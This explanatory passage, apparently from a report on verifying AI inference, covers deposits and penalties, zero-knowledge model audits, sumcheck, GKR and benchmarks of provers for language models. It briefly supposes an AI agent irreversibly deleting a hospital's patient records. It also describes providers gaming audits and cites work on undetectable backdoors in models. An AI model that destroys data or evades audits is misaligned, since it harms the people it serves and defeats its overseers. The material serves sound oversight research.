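In *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) found a flaw in the usual calculation when one deposit backs many decisions. Suppose each detected falsehood costs the insurer 20% of its remaining deposit. With the same 2% and 95%, a deposit of about $110,500 is just enough to deter it from falsifying a $420 claim. After the first detection, the deposit falls to $88,400 and the expected penalty for another falsehood to $336, so cheating becomes profitable. They estimate that operators of three real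 services, including EigenAI and VeriLLM, could earn between 1.5% and 8% more by cheating, even though all three services pass the test for a single decision. Taking the whole deposit at the first detection removes this incentive. So would making the operator top up its deposit after each penalty, because the original calculation holds while the deposit stays the same.

### When penalties don't deter

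This assumes an operator that weighs costs against gains and can pay. An insurer close to bankruptcy has little to lose from a fine it can't pay. An employee who alters a log for a friend gets the benefit while the company pays the fine. Guo and colleagues assume a provider that wants to save or make money, and they exclude one that would spend extra to serve users a different model, as a saboteur might. The agent doesn't pay fines either, so a penalty can improve its behavior only through how the operator responds.

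Penalties also work poorly when the harm can't be undone. The insurer can pay the carpet claim late, with interest, but if an agent deletes a hospital's only copy of its patient records, a fine after the month-end audit won't restore them. Actions like this have to be checked before they take effect, and all of them have to be checked, because a 2% sample would let 98% of the mistakes through.

### Testing the committed model

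Besides checking what the agent did, the auditor can test how the committed model would handle new cases, for example to find out whether it is accurate or treats groups of customers equally. The operator may want to keep the model secret, so researchers use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes a general version of this kind of audit. The developer commits to its training data and the model's weights, a user sends a function to compute on them, and the developer returns the result with a proof that it is correct.

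A correct proof can still mislead the auditor if the provider knows the audit data before committing to a model. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, showed that a dishonest provider could exploit this to certify a model at over 99% accuracy on the audit data when its accuracy on fresh cases from the same population was below 30%. They examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six don't specify when the provider sees the audit data, but they suggest using public datasets, which a provider could study in advance.

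The cryptography in these schemes did what its designers claimed. It proved that the committed model did well on one particular dataset, while an auditor wants to know how the model will do on the cases it meets in use. Luck and colleagues therefore define a secure audit in terms of the model's true error rate, meaning its error rate over the whole population of cases. Let t be the highest true error rate the auditor will accept, and let δ be a margin for sampling error. For accuracy, their definition requires that:

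- an honest provider whose model has a true error rate of at most t almost always passes
- the provider can't change the model after committing to it
- the auditor learns nothing about the model beyond the fact that it passed
- a provider whose model has a true error rate above t + 2δ almost always fails, however it built the model

Models between t and t + 2δ may pass or fail. The definition has to allow this because no sample of reasonable size can reliably tell an error rate of 5% from one of 5.1%. The formal version of the last requirement is a little stronger. A provider that passes must have a good enough model that matches its commitment, so it can't pass with a proof about a model it doesn't have.

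Their remedy, called commit-sample-prove, puts the moves in the right order:

1. The provider commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws fresh test cases at random and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model's error rate on those cases is at most t + δ.

Testing after the commitment works because the test cases are independent of the model. Once the model is fixed, the chance of an error on each fresh case equals the model's true error rate, so over many cases the observed rate is unlikely to be far from the true one. If the provider sees the cases first, it can build the model around them, and the observed rate is almost no evidence of the true one. One of the nine schemes already used this order. It also made the client commit to its test set at the start, so neither side could adapt to the other.

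### How many fresh cases

The number of cases comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. For n independent cases, the chance that the observed error rate is off by δ or more is at most:

```
2 × e^(−2nδ²)
```

To be within 5 percentage points with 99% confidence, the auditor needs 2 × e^(−2n × 0.05²) to be at most 0.01, which gives n ≥ ln(200) / 0.005, or about 1,060 cases. This number doesn't depend on the size of the model or on how many claims the insurer handles.

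If the auditor sets t at 5%, the model passes with up to 106 errors in the 1,060 cases, or 10%. A model with a true error rate of 5% or less will pass at least 99% of the time, and one with a rate above 15% will fail at least 99% of the time. Narrowing this wide gap by halving δ takes four times as many cases. Luck and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases for a margin of 2 points or 40,000 for a margin of 1 point, either of which brings the chance of a wrong result below 0.1%.

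Someone also has to know the right answers. For the claims agent, experienced handlers would have to decide 1,060 claims themselves, and they might disagree about what counts as a sudden leak.

Demographic parity, a common fairness measure, avoids this problem because it only compares the rates at which the model approves claims from two groups. It needs more data, though, because the auditor has to estimate two rates, and the smaller group's size limits the precision. With the same 5-point margin and 99% confidence, the bound that Luck and colleagues prove requires about 1,200 cases from the smaller group. If that group makes up 5% of claimants, a simple random sample would need about 24,000 claims to include that many, so it makes sense to sample each group separately.

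The errors in the two rates can also add up. If the auditor wants a gap of at most 5 points between the groups, a model can pass with an observed gap of 15 points, and the guarantee only rules out a true gap above 25, so an insurer could pass while treating one group much worse than the other. With a 1-point margin, the guarantee would rule out a true gap above 9 points, but the audit would need about 30,000 cases from the smaller group.

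The auditor usually can't reuse its test cases, because the provider sees them during the audit and could build its next model around them. It can collect new cases for each audit, use more elaborate cryptography to hide them from the provider during the test, or audit the model on real customers' cases. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) uses the last approach. The provider commits to the questions customers send and the answers they get, and later proves to the auditor that the gap between groups in those answers is below a public threshold. The customers don't have to take part in the audit, and the auditor doesn't see their data. The result covers only people who used the service, so it can't show how the model would treat anyone else.

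### What a pass leaves open

Even a well-designed audit can miss rare failures. Suppose the agent mishandles one kind of claim that makes up 1 in 10,000. A sample of 1,060 claims has about a 10% chance of including one, and a single extra error would hardly change the overall error rate. If the auditor checks 1,060 claims for one specific failure and finds none, it can be 95% confident that the failure affects fewer than about 0.3% of claims. For an insurer with 10,000 claims a month, that could still mean nearly 30 people each month.

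Conditions can also change after the audit. Suppose the agent decides 98% of ordinary leak claims correctly but only 60% of flood claims. If floods make up 5% of claims during the audit, its accuracy is about 96%. After a wet winter in which they make up half, the same model is right only 79% of the time. The commitment shows that the model hasn't changed, but it doesn't reveal this drop in accuracy. New policy wording or customers learning which phrases get a claim approved could have a similar effect.

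Finally, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can hide behavior in it that no feasible amount of testing will reveal.

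## Proof: how a weak verifier checks a long computation

When the insurer opens the carpet log, the auditor finds a referral that the committed model supposedly wrote. The auditor could confirm this by running the model again, but that requires the weights, which the insurer wants to keep secret, and as much computing as the original run. With a cryptographic proof, the auditor needs neither. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, although producing one for a single pass through a 13-billion-weight model takes close to 15 minutes.

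### Completeness and soundness

In an interactive proof, a prover claims that a function f gives the output y on the input x. The prover and the verifier exchange messages, the verifier makes some random choices, and at the end it accepts or rejects. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, defines such a system by two conditions:

- **Completeness:** if y = f(x) and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − δc.
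- **Soundness:** if y ≠ f(x), the verifier accepts with probability at most δs, whatever the prover does.

By convention, both error rates must be at most 1/3, but repetition reduces the soundness error quickly. If honest provers always pass, the verifier can run the protocol 81 times and accept only if every run succeeds. A false claim then passes with probability at most 1/3^81, which is less than 1 in 2^128. This probability comes entirely from the verifier's random choices, so the bound holds for each false claim, regardless of how often provers lie.

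In most practical systems, honest provers always pass, which removes the false alarms that made large penalties unfair in the last section. If the auditor demands proofs for 2% of claims, a penalty of just over $21,000 is enough to deter the insurer from falsifying a $420 claim, compared with about $48,000 when the auditor relies on the AI log reader.

The soundness condition above covers every prover, even one with unlimited computing power. An argument is a weaker system that is sound only against provers with realistic computing power. False claims can have convincing "proofs" in an argument, but finding one would require breaking some cryptography, such as a hash function. Nearly all practical systems are arguments, although people usually call them proofs. The difference matters more after this year's discoveries about elliptic curves, because a faster attack on curves could break an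 argument that relies on them but not a true proof.

The verifier and the claims auditor both need randomness. Thaler points out that if the verifier made no random choices, the prover could predict all its messages, and a written statement could replace the conversation. The claims auditor has to keep its sample unpredictable for the same reason.

### Checking a matrix product

Running a neural network is mostly matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and each entry of the product AB combines a row of A with a column of B. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a claimed product C without recomputing it. The verifier picks a random column of numbers r, computes A(Br) and Cr, and accepts if they match.

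The examples in this section use arithmetic modulo 101, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101. Because 101 is prime, division works too, and such a number system is called a finite field. Suppose the prover gets one entry wrong, giving 51 where the true product has 50:

```
A = 1 2     B = 5 6     true AB = 19 22     claimed C = 19 22
    3 4         7 8               43 50                 43 51

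r     = (3, 10)
Br    = (75, 101)  → (75, 0)
A(Br) = (75, 225)  → (75, 23)
Cr    = (277, 639) → (75, 33)
```

The second entries differ, so the verifier rejects. The wrong entry shifts the result by exactly the second number in r, so the verifier misses the error only if that number is 0, which has a probability of 1/101. However many entries are wrong, the probability of accepting C is at most 1/101. This is because, in any row of C that contains an error, once every number in r is fixed except one that multiplies a wrong entry, only one value of that last number makes the row's errors cancel out.

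The check is fast because the verifier never multiplies two matrices. It computes Br, multiplies A by the result, and multiplies the claimed product by r. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, these three steps take about 50 million multiplications of numbers, compared with 69 billion for computing the product the ordinary way.

Faster ways to multiply matrices narrow this gap but can't close it. Thaler's textbook gives the best known running time as about n^2.37 for n-by-n matrices. In November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, which Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Amir Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) explains the faster algorithm. Freivalds' check takes about n² steps, so it will always be faster than multiplying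 for large enough matrices.

To use this check in the claims audit, the verifier would still have to read all of A, B and C, and in a language model one of these matrices contains secret weights. It would also need every intermediate result in the network. The sumcheck protocol reduces what the verifier has to see to a few numbers.

### The sumcheck protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised sumcheck to verify the sum of a polynomial over every combination of zeros and ones. A small example is g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3, modulo 101. Its four values are g(0,0) = 3, g(0,1) = 3, g(1,0) = 4 and g(1,1) = 6, which add up to 16. The protocol lets the verifier check this total while evaluating g only once:

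1. The prover claims that the sum is 16. It then adds up g over the two values of y, leaves x as a variable X, and sends the result: g(X,0) + g(X,1) = 4X + 6.
2. The verifier checks that this message agrees with the claim. At X = 0 it gives 6 and at X = 1 it gives 10, and 6 + 10 = 16. The verifier then picks a random challenge, 5, and computes 4 × 5 + 6 = 26.
3. The prover now has to show that g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 26. It sends g(5,Y) = 10Y + 8.
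4. The verifier checks that 8 + 18 = 26. It picks a second random challenge, 7, and computes 10 × 7 + 8 = 78.
5. The verifier evaluates g(5,7) = 2 × 5 × 7 + 5 + 3 = 78 itself. The values match, so it accepts.

Each round replaces a claim about a sum with a claim about a sum half as long, until only one value is left.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 17. It can't send 4X + 6, because the verifier would notice that 6 + 10 isn't 17. It might pretend that g(1,1) is 7 and send 5X + 6, which passes the first check because 6 + 11 = 17. But at the challenge 5, this polynomial gives 31 instead of the true value, 26, so the prover has to defend another false claim. It sends 15Y + 8, which passes because 8 + 23 = 31. At the challenge 7, this gives 113, or 12 modulo 101. The verifier computes g(5,7), gets 78 instead of 12, and rejects.

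No other strategy gives the prover a much better chance. Any first message that adds up to 17 is a different straight line from 4X + 6, and two different lines meet at no more than one point. The prover escapes in the first round only if the challenge lands on that point, which happens with probability at most 1/101. Otherwise it starts the second round with a false claim and again has at most a 1/101 chance of escaping. Its total chance is therefore at most 2/101, or about 2%.

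The verifier must also reject any message that isn't a straight line. Otherwise the prover could send a complicated polynomial that equals 4X + 6 everywhere except at X = 0, where it gives 7. Its values at 0 and 1 would add up to 17, and it would match the correct line at 100 of the 101 possible challenges.

The order of the moves matters just as much. If the prover knew in advance that the first challenge would be 5, it could send 60X + 29. The values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to 17 modulo 101, as required, and at X = 5 it gives 26, the true value. The prover could then answer honestly for the rest of the protocol, and the verifier would accept a false total. Each round is a small commit-then-challenge protocol, in which the prover fixes a polynomial before learning where the verifier will test it.

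The same reasoning works for longer sums. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) sets it out by looking at the first round in which the prover's message is wrong and then adding up the chance of escape over all the rounds. For a polynomial with n variables over a field F, *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives the soundness error as:

```
n × d / |F|
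```

Here |F| is the number of elements in the field, and d can be the highest power of any single variable. In the example, n = 2, d = 1 and |F| = 101, which gives 2/101.

The savings are trivial for four terms but grow quickly. A sum over 30 variables has more than a billion terms, and with sumcheck the verifier checks it in 30 rounds with one evaluation of the polynomial. With d = 2 and a field of about 2^128 elements, the verifier accepts a false total with probability below 1 in 2^122. The prover does only a constant factor more work than computing the sum requires.

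A matrix product fits this form because each of its entries is a sum. The entry in row i and column j is the sum of A(i,k) × B(k,j) over every k. If k has 4,096 possible values, it can be written in 12 binary digits, so sumcheck needs only 12 rounds. At the end, the verifier needs one value from an encoding of A and one from an encoding of B, instead of both matrices.

### How one error spreads

These encodings are why so few challenges are enough. The polynomial g in the example encodes the table 3, 3, 4, 6. It is the only polynomial with no power of x or y above the first that takes those four values when x and y are 0 or 1. It also has a value at every other pair of numbers, so it extends the table from 4 entries to 101 × 101 = 10,201.

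If the prover changes the last entry from 6 to 7, the encoding becomes g(x, y) + xy. The two encodings differ wherever x and y are both nonzero, which is at 10,000 of the 10,201 points. A verifier that checks one random point of the encoding therefore finds the change 98% of the time, compared with 25% if it checks one random entry of the original table.

The contrast is much greater for large tables. If one entry is wrong in a table of 1,048,576, checking one raw entry at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. The table's encoding has 20 variables, and by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different encodings of this size agree on at most 20/|F| of their points. If the field F has 2^128 elements, checking one random point of the encoding will almost certainly expose the error. In the last section's formula for random checks, this amounts to raising p, the fraction of false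 records, from about one in a million to nearly 1.

The encoding can expose an error only if the verifier has something to compare the encoded data with. In the example, the verifier knows the true g. But an encoding of the claims log can't expose a false entry that the harness wrote before the insurer committed to the log.

### Chaining sumchecks through a network

A neural network consists of layers, each computed from the one before, rather than one big sum. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum showed how to link sumchecks through such layers, in what is now called the GKR protocol. The protocol applies to circuits, which are computations written as layers of additions and multiplications.

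The method starts from the output and works back to the input. Suppose the table 3, 3, 4, 6 is a layer in the middle of a circuit, and the verifier has reached the claim that its encoding equals 78 at the point (5,7). This time the verifier can't evaluate g itself, because it doesn't know the table. But the value at (5,7) is a weighted sum of the four entries, and the weights depend only on the point:

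```
78 = 24×3 − 28×3 − 30×4 + 35×6
```

Suppose also that the circuit computed each entry by multiplying two numbers from the layer below: 1 × 3, 3 × 1, 2 × 2 and 2 × 3. Then:

```
78 = 24×(1×3) − 28×(3×1) − 30×(2×2) + 35×(2×3)
```

This is another sum, so the prover and verifier can run another sumcheck on it. At the end, the verifier has two claims about the layer below, one for each factor. It merges them into one using another random challenge, because otherwise the number of claims would double at every layer. The process repeats until the claim is about the circuit's input, which the verifier has, so it can check that claim itself.

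Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, proved that the verifier's work grows roughly in line with the length of the input and with a power of the number of layers in the circuit, but only with a power of the logarithm of the circuit's total size. A wide, shallow circuit therefore takes much less work to check than to run. Neural networks suit the method because they have relatively few layers and do a huge amount of work in each. The circuit also has to be regular enough to have a short description, or the verifier would spend as long reading it as running it. The protocol is a proof in the strict sense because its guarantee holds whatever the prover's computing power.

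### Committing to a polynomial

In the claims audit, the model's weights are part of the circuit's input. To finish the GKR protocol, the verifier needs the value of the weights' encoding at a random point, but it can't compute that value because it isn't allowed to see the weights. It also can't rely on the insurer to report the value, since the insurer could give whatever number made the checks pass.

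A polynomial commitment solves this. The prover commits to a whole polynomial with a short string and can later reveal the polynomial's value at any point the verifier names, with a proof that the value is right. The Merkle tree described earlier could open only one record at a time, but the polynomial's value at a random point usually depends on every entry in the table, so one opening tests them all together.

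Pedersen commitments give a simple version. Suppose the prover has committed separately to the table entries 3, 3, 4 and 6, in a system whose exponents also wrap around at 101. Multiplying Pedersen commitments adds the values inside them, so the verifier can raise the four commitments to the powers 24, −28, −30 and 35 and multiply the results to get a commitment to 78. The prover opens only this combined commitment, so the table entries stay hidden. The prover can't choose a convenient answer because the verifier built the combined commitment itself.

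This version needs one commitment per entry, which is impractical for billions of weights. As Xia and colleagues explain, practical schemes compress the whole table, either into a combination of millions of points on an elliptic curve or into a Merkle tree over an encoded copy of the data. Both are binding only under a computational assumption, so adding either to GKR turns the proof into an argument. Designers can choose the commitment largely independently of the rest of the system, so they can replace a curve-based scheme with a hash-based one and keep the sumchecks as they are.

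### Looking up what arithmetic can't express

Neural networks also use functions that are awkward to build from additions and multiplications. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. But modulo 101, −1 and 100 are the same number, so there is no simple arithmetic test for whether a number is negative. Other awkward functions involve exponentials or square roots.

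A lookup argument replaces the calculation with a table of permitted answers. For inputs from −2 to 2, the ReLU table contains the pairs (−2,0), (−1,0), (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2). The prover shows that every input–output pair it used appears in this table, without revealing which pairs they were.

One way to do this uses fractions. Suppose the prover used (−1,0) twice and (2,2) once. It commits to these pairs and to how many times it used each table entry. The verifier then picks a random number, say 10, and each pair (a, b) becomes the single number a + 10b, so (−1,0) becomes −1 and (2,2) becomes 22. The verifier picks a second random number, say 30, and the prover shows that two sums are equal:

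```
pairs used:         1/(30+1) + 1/(30−22) + 1/(30+1)
table with counts:  2/(30+1) + 1/(30−22)
```

If the prover had used the false pair (−1,1), the first sum would include 1/(30−9), which matches nothing in the table. The prover fixed the counts before the verifier picked 30, so only luck could make the sums equal. Both sides are sums, so sumcheck can verify them. The work grows with the number of lookups and the size of the table.

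Tables can also keep numbers in range. This matters because the $420 carpet claim and a $16 claim are the same number modulo 101. Real systems avoid this by using much larger primes and proving that values stay within set limits.

### Zero knowledge

Plain sumcheck leaks information. In the example, the first message, 4X + 6, reveals that the two entries with x = 0 add up to 6 and the two with x = 1 add up to 10. If the entries were model weights, enough audits could reveal a lot about the model.

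A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier could have produced, on its own and without the secret data, a conversation that looks just like the real one. The verifier therefore learns nothing from the real conversation except that the claim is true.

Sumcheck can achieve this by adding random noise that cancels out of the final result. Before the protocol starts, the prover commits to a random polynomial, for example h(x, y) = 17x + 40y + 9, and states its sum, which is 49 modulo 101. The verifier picks a random multiplier, 3, and they run sumcheck on g + 3h. The total should be 16 + 3 × 49 = 163, which is 62 modulo 101. The prover's first message is now 5X + 79, which passes because its values at X = 0 and X = 1, 79 and 84, also add up to 163. The verifier can't recover the subtotals 6 and 10 from this message without knowing h. A full system also hides the final value, 78.

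When the data is hidden, the insurer has to prove that it knows weights and a random value that match its commitment, and that those weights produce the referral. Cryptographers call this a proof of knowledge. Proving only that such weights exist is almost worthless with a perfectly hiding commitment, such as Pedersen's, because every possible set of weights matches the commitment with some random value. If the insurer knew two different sets of weights with matching random values, it would have broken the commitment's binding property, so a proof of knowledge holds it to the model it committed to.

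### Replacing the verifier with a hash

The protocols so far need the verifier to be online to send challenges, and they convince only that verifier. A claimant who reads the transcript later can't rule out that the insurer and the auditor agreed on the challenges beforehand.

In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to remove the interaction. The prover computes each challenge by hashing everything up to that point. In the sumcheck example, it would hash the description of g, the claimed total of 16 and the message 4X + 6 to get the first challenge, then add the second message and hash again to get the second. The proof becomes a single file that the insurer can attach when it issues a decision. Anyone can recompute the hashes and check the proof years later.

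Against a live verifier, a prover falsely claiming 17 gets one attempt, with a 2% chance of success. With hashes, the prover can privately try different false messages until one produces a challenge that the false claim survives. Modulo 101, this would probably take no more than a few hundred tries. Fiat–Shamir is therefore safe only when the chance of success per attempt is astronomically small, which is one reason real systems use such large fields. For the same reason, it can't replace outside randomness in choosing which claims to audit.

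The usual security argument treats the hash function as perfectly random, but no real hash function is. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, showed that replacing the verifier with a hash can make some GKR-based systems unsound, whichever hash function they use.

Researchers recommend several safeguards:

- **Hash the whole statement.** Every challenge should depend on the circuit, the input, the claimed output and all the commitments. Some systems have left the statement out by mistake, and Khovratovich and colleagues note that this has led to real attacks. A prover could otherwise work out the challenges first and choose a statement to fit them.
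- **Hash what the program generates.** Many systems produce the final equations automatically from a program. Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, proves that taking the first challenge from those equations, instead of from the program, makes the system as sound as it would be if nobody had generated them.
- **Limit the circuits.** Khovratovich and colleagues suggest allowing only circuits that are too simple to compute the hash function, but they don't know whether this is enough. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, call it "highly impractical", because hash functions are deliberately simple and proof systems have to handle large circuits.
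- **Make challenges slow to compute.** Arnon and Yogev instead require the prover to solve a puzzle before it can compute a challenge. Solving the puzzle takes more work than the circuit can do, while the verifier can check the solution quickly. Their security proof covers protocols with three messages and uses an idealized model of the hash function.

Opinions differ on how urgent this is. The blog post *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* describes the result as exciting in theory but unlikely to lead to practical attacks. The company behind Expander, a proof system already in use, nevertheless added protections after Khovratovich and colleagues contacted it. An insurer that writes the program it later makes proofs about has more room to cheat than most provers, so the auditor should at least insist on a published circuit in a standard form. For disputed claims, the auditor can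 also avoid the problem by sending its own random challenges, since the interactive protocol remains sound.

### The statement that a proof establishes

With all these parts in place, the insurer can prove the following about the carpet claim:

```
The prover knows weights w and a random value r such that
    Commit(w; r) = the string published at the start of the month
    f(w, x, s)   = y
```

Here f is the program that runs the model, x is the input, s is the seed for the random choices, and y is the output. In words, the committed program gave this output on this input.

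The auditor has to fix what each symbol refers to, because the proof covers only what the statement contains. If x isn't linked to the insurer's earlier commitment to the claim's inputs, the insurer could run the right model on an edited invoice and produce a valid proof. The seed s must be the one that the insurer and the auditor chose together. Xia and colleagues note that the systems they measured first convert a model's numbers to integers or a similar fixed format. In those systems, the program f in the proof is the converted model. If the insurer serves customers with the original version, the two may sometimes give different answers.

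The function must also have an exact mathematical definition, so ordinary interactive proofs don't cover a computation that consults a person, as Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate*.

If the statement is complete, a valid proof shows that the declared model handled the carpet claim and ran correctly on the committed inputs. The agent's stated reasoning is part of the output y, so the proof also shows that the model wrote "slow leak", but not that this reason decided the claim. The proof would be just as valid if the claimant's postcode had decided it.

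## Proving what a language model computed, and the cost

To prove that its model wrote the carpet referral, the insurer has to express the model's computation as arithmetic on whole numbers, because sumcheck and lookup arguments need exact values. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) estimates that when a 32-billion-weight model processes 16,384 tokens, the prover has to commit to about 600 billion values.

### Turning the model into whole numbers

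Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the computer uses the scores to pick the next token. These steps combine matrix multiplications with other functions, such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities.

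Computers normally do this arithmetic in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of leading digits and rounds after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. With four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000 + 0.8, which rounds to 1,001. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they are handling. The scores then shift slightly, which can change a token, and Solberg points out that one changed token changes every token after it.

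A prover avoids this by using a quantized model in which every number is an integer. Suppose one small step multiplies the inputs 0.81 and −0.40 by the weights 0.52 and 0.26 and adds the results, which gives 0.3172. To quantize the numbers in steps of 1/64, multiply each by 64 and round:

```
inputs:    0.81 → 52      −0.40 → −26
weights:   0.52 → 33       0.26 → 17
result:    52×33 − 26×17 = 1,274
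```

Dividing 1,274 by 64² gives 0.311, an error of about 2%. The next layer also takes inputs in steps of 1/64, so the quantized model divides 1,274 by 64 and rounds to 20.

The proof has to cover the rounding too. The prover supplies the rounded value, 20, and the remainder, −6. It then proves that 64 × 20 − 6 = 1,274 and uses a lookup to show that the remainder is between −32 and 31. Without the lookup, the prover could round to 21 and claim a remainder of −70.

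### One pass through the prover

With the model in this form, a proof of one reply takes five steps:

1. The insurer commits to the quantized weights. It does this once per model and reuses the commitment for every claim.
2. It runs the model and keeps the execution trace, which contains every intermediate value in every layer.
3. It commits to the trace before the challenges begin.
4. Starting from the output and working back to the input, it proves the matrix products with sumchecks and the other functions with lookups.
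5. These checks end in claims about the encoded weights and trace at a few random points, and the insurer opens its commitments at those points.

Storing 600 billion values at four bytes each takes 2.4 terabytes, far more than a GPU can hold. So Solberg's prover, Sable, works through the model one layer at a time and recomputes values instead of storing them.

Sable does its arithmetic modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion, because computers handle numbers that small quickly. The designer has to make sure no sum grows large enough to wrap around, as the $420 claim did when it became $16 modulo 101. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can reach about 540 million, so it doesn't wrap around.

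The lookup argument can wrap around as well. It adds one fraction for every pair of values the prover uses. If a prover used the false pair (−1,1) exactly 101 times, those fractions would add up to 101/(30−9), which is 0 modulo 101, so the false pairs would not change the sum. A 16,384-token proof needs about 700 billion lookups, a number much larger than Sable's prime. Solberg splits the lookups into groups smaller than the prime, so no pair can occur often enough in a group to cancel out.

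A model writes its reply one token at a time, but the prover doesn't need a separate proof for each token. The scores used to choose each token depend only on the text before it, so a single pass over the finished text gives the scores for the whole reply. The proof then shows that each token follows from its scores. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to cover every generated token without building the slower token-by-token process into the proof.

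If the agent picks tokens partly at random, the proof also has to cover the random choices. Sable computes them from a seed named in the statement, so the insurer can't keep rerunning the carpet claim until the agent refers it, provided the insurer doesn't control the seed. Sable also proves that the reply stopped where it should have. Solberg notes that FlashProve, a prover from Anthropic, doesn't check random sampling and would accept a reply cut short as a complete, shorter one.

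### Serving in floating point, proving in integers

An integer proof covers only the integer version of the model, so it matters how often that version differs from the floating-point model that customers use. In Solberg's test on Wikipedia text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's integer model differed from its original at 6.8% of positions on one set of text and 9.4% on another.

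Most of these differences probably do little harm. For two newer Qwen models, Solberg's integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But even rare differences matter when the insurer has to prove one particular reply. If two versions had a 99.9% chance of agreeing on each token, independently of the others, they would write the same 1,000-token reply about 37% of the time.

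An honest insurer could therefore be unable to prove that its declared model wrote a reply, even when it did. Song (2026) makes this objection to integer proofs in *FlashProve-Next* and adds that a failure to produce a proof can itself leak information about the model's hidden values. If the auditor counted a missing proof as a failure, it would punish honest insurers, but if it excused missing proofs, dishonest insurers could avoid the check by claiming they were unable to produce one.

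One solution is to prove something weaker, for instance that each token in the reply is plausible under the integer model. FlashProve has an optional check of this kind, but it works poorly for close decisions. If the agent would refer the carpet claim in 30% of runs, "refer" and "approve" are both plausible, and a loose test could accept either. Song instead checks the floating-point computation itself, within a tolerance and on a random sample of its parts, so it has the weaknesses of sampling.

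For the claims audit, the cleanest solution is for the insurer to serve customers with the integer model and name that model in the declared procedure. The insurer loses a little accuracy, but the auditor can check exactly whether the declared model wrote the referral.

### What existing systems achieve

The 15-minute proof in the last section comes from zkLLM, published in 2024. Xia and colleagues list its time as 803 seconds for a 2,048-token prompt. Qu, Sun and colleagues then built zkGPT for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. DeepProve and zkAgent, both from 2026, prove the generation of whole sequences by small models.

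*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports results for a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick. The model has 400 billion weights but uses about 17 billion for each token, and the work of proving a token depends mainly on the weights it uses. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) says that the only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At FlashProve's rate, the same number of tokens would take about nine seconds.

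| System | Model | Hardware | Reported result | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | one A100 GPU | 2,048 tokens in 803 s | 2.6 |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | CPU server | 21.8 s per pass, apparently of 32 tokens | 1.5 |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million weights | CPU server | 174 tokens a minute | 2.9 |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | CPU server | 86 tokens a minute | 1.4 |
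| zkAgent | GPT-2 | CPU server | 0.30 s per generated token | 3.3 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | one H100 GPU | 53 tokens a second | 53 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | one H100 GPU | 110 tokens a second | 110 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 s | 44 |

DeepProve reaches 1,855 tokens a minute when it spreads the work over several machines. Checking its proofs takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. A FlashProve proof is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens is about 141 megabytes and takes 19 seconds.

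*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately, so many machines can work at once. A chain of hashes links the proofs and shows that each layer's output is the next layer's input. For functions such as softmax, *NanoZK* uses lookup tables with 65,536 entries, which have almost no measurable effect on how well the model predicts text. Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128 numbers per token, where a proof took 94 seconds on one processor. For GPT-2, whose layers are 768 wide, Wang projects 68 seconds per layer on a GPU. At that rate, proving its 12 layers one after another would take about 14 minutes.

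Attestable is a startup founded in 2025, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*. It published its figure for Gemma 4 in August 2026. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the company's technical post labels the benchmarks "alpha results" and reports proofs of 4 to 8 megabytes that take less than a second to check. The post doesn't name the proof system, and noze found no public prover as of 12 August, so outsiders couldn't rerun the test or check whether the system is sound. Anthropic and Solberg released their code in November.

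### Why the figures can't be ranked

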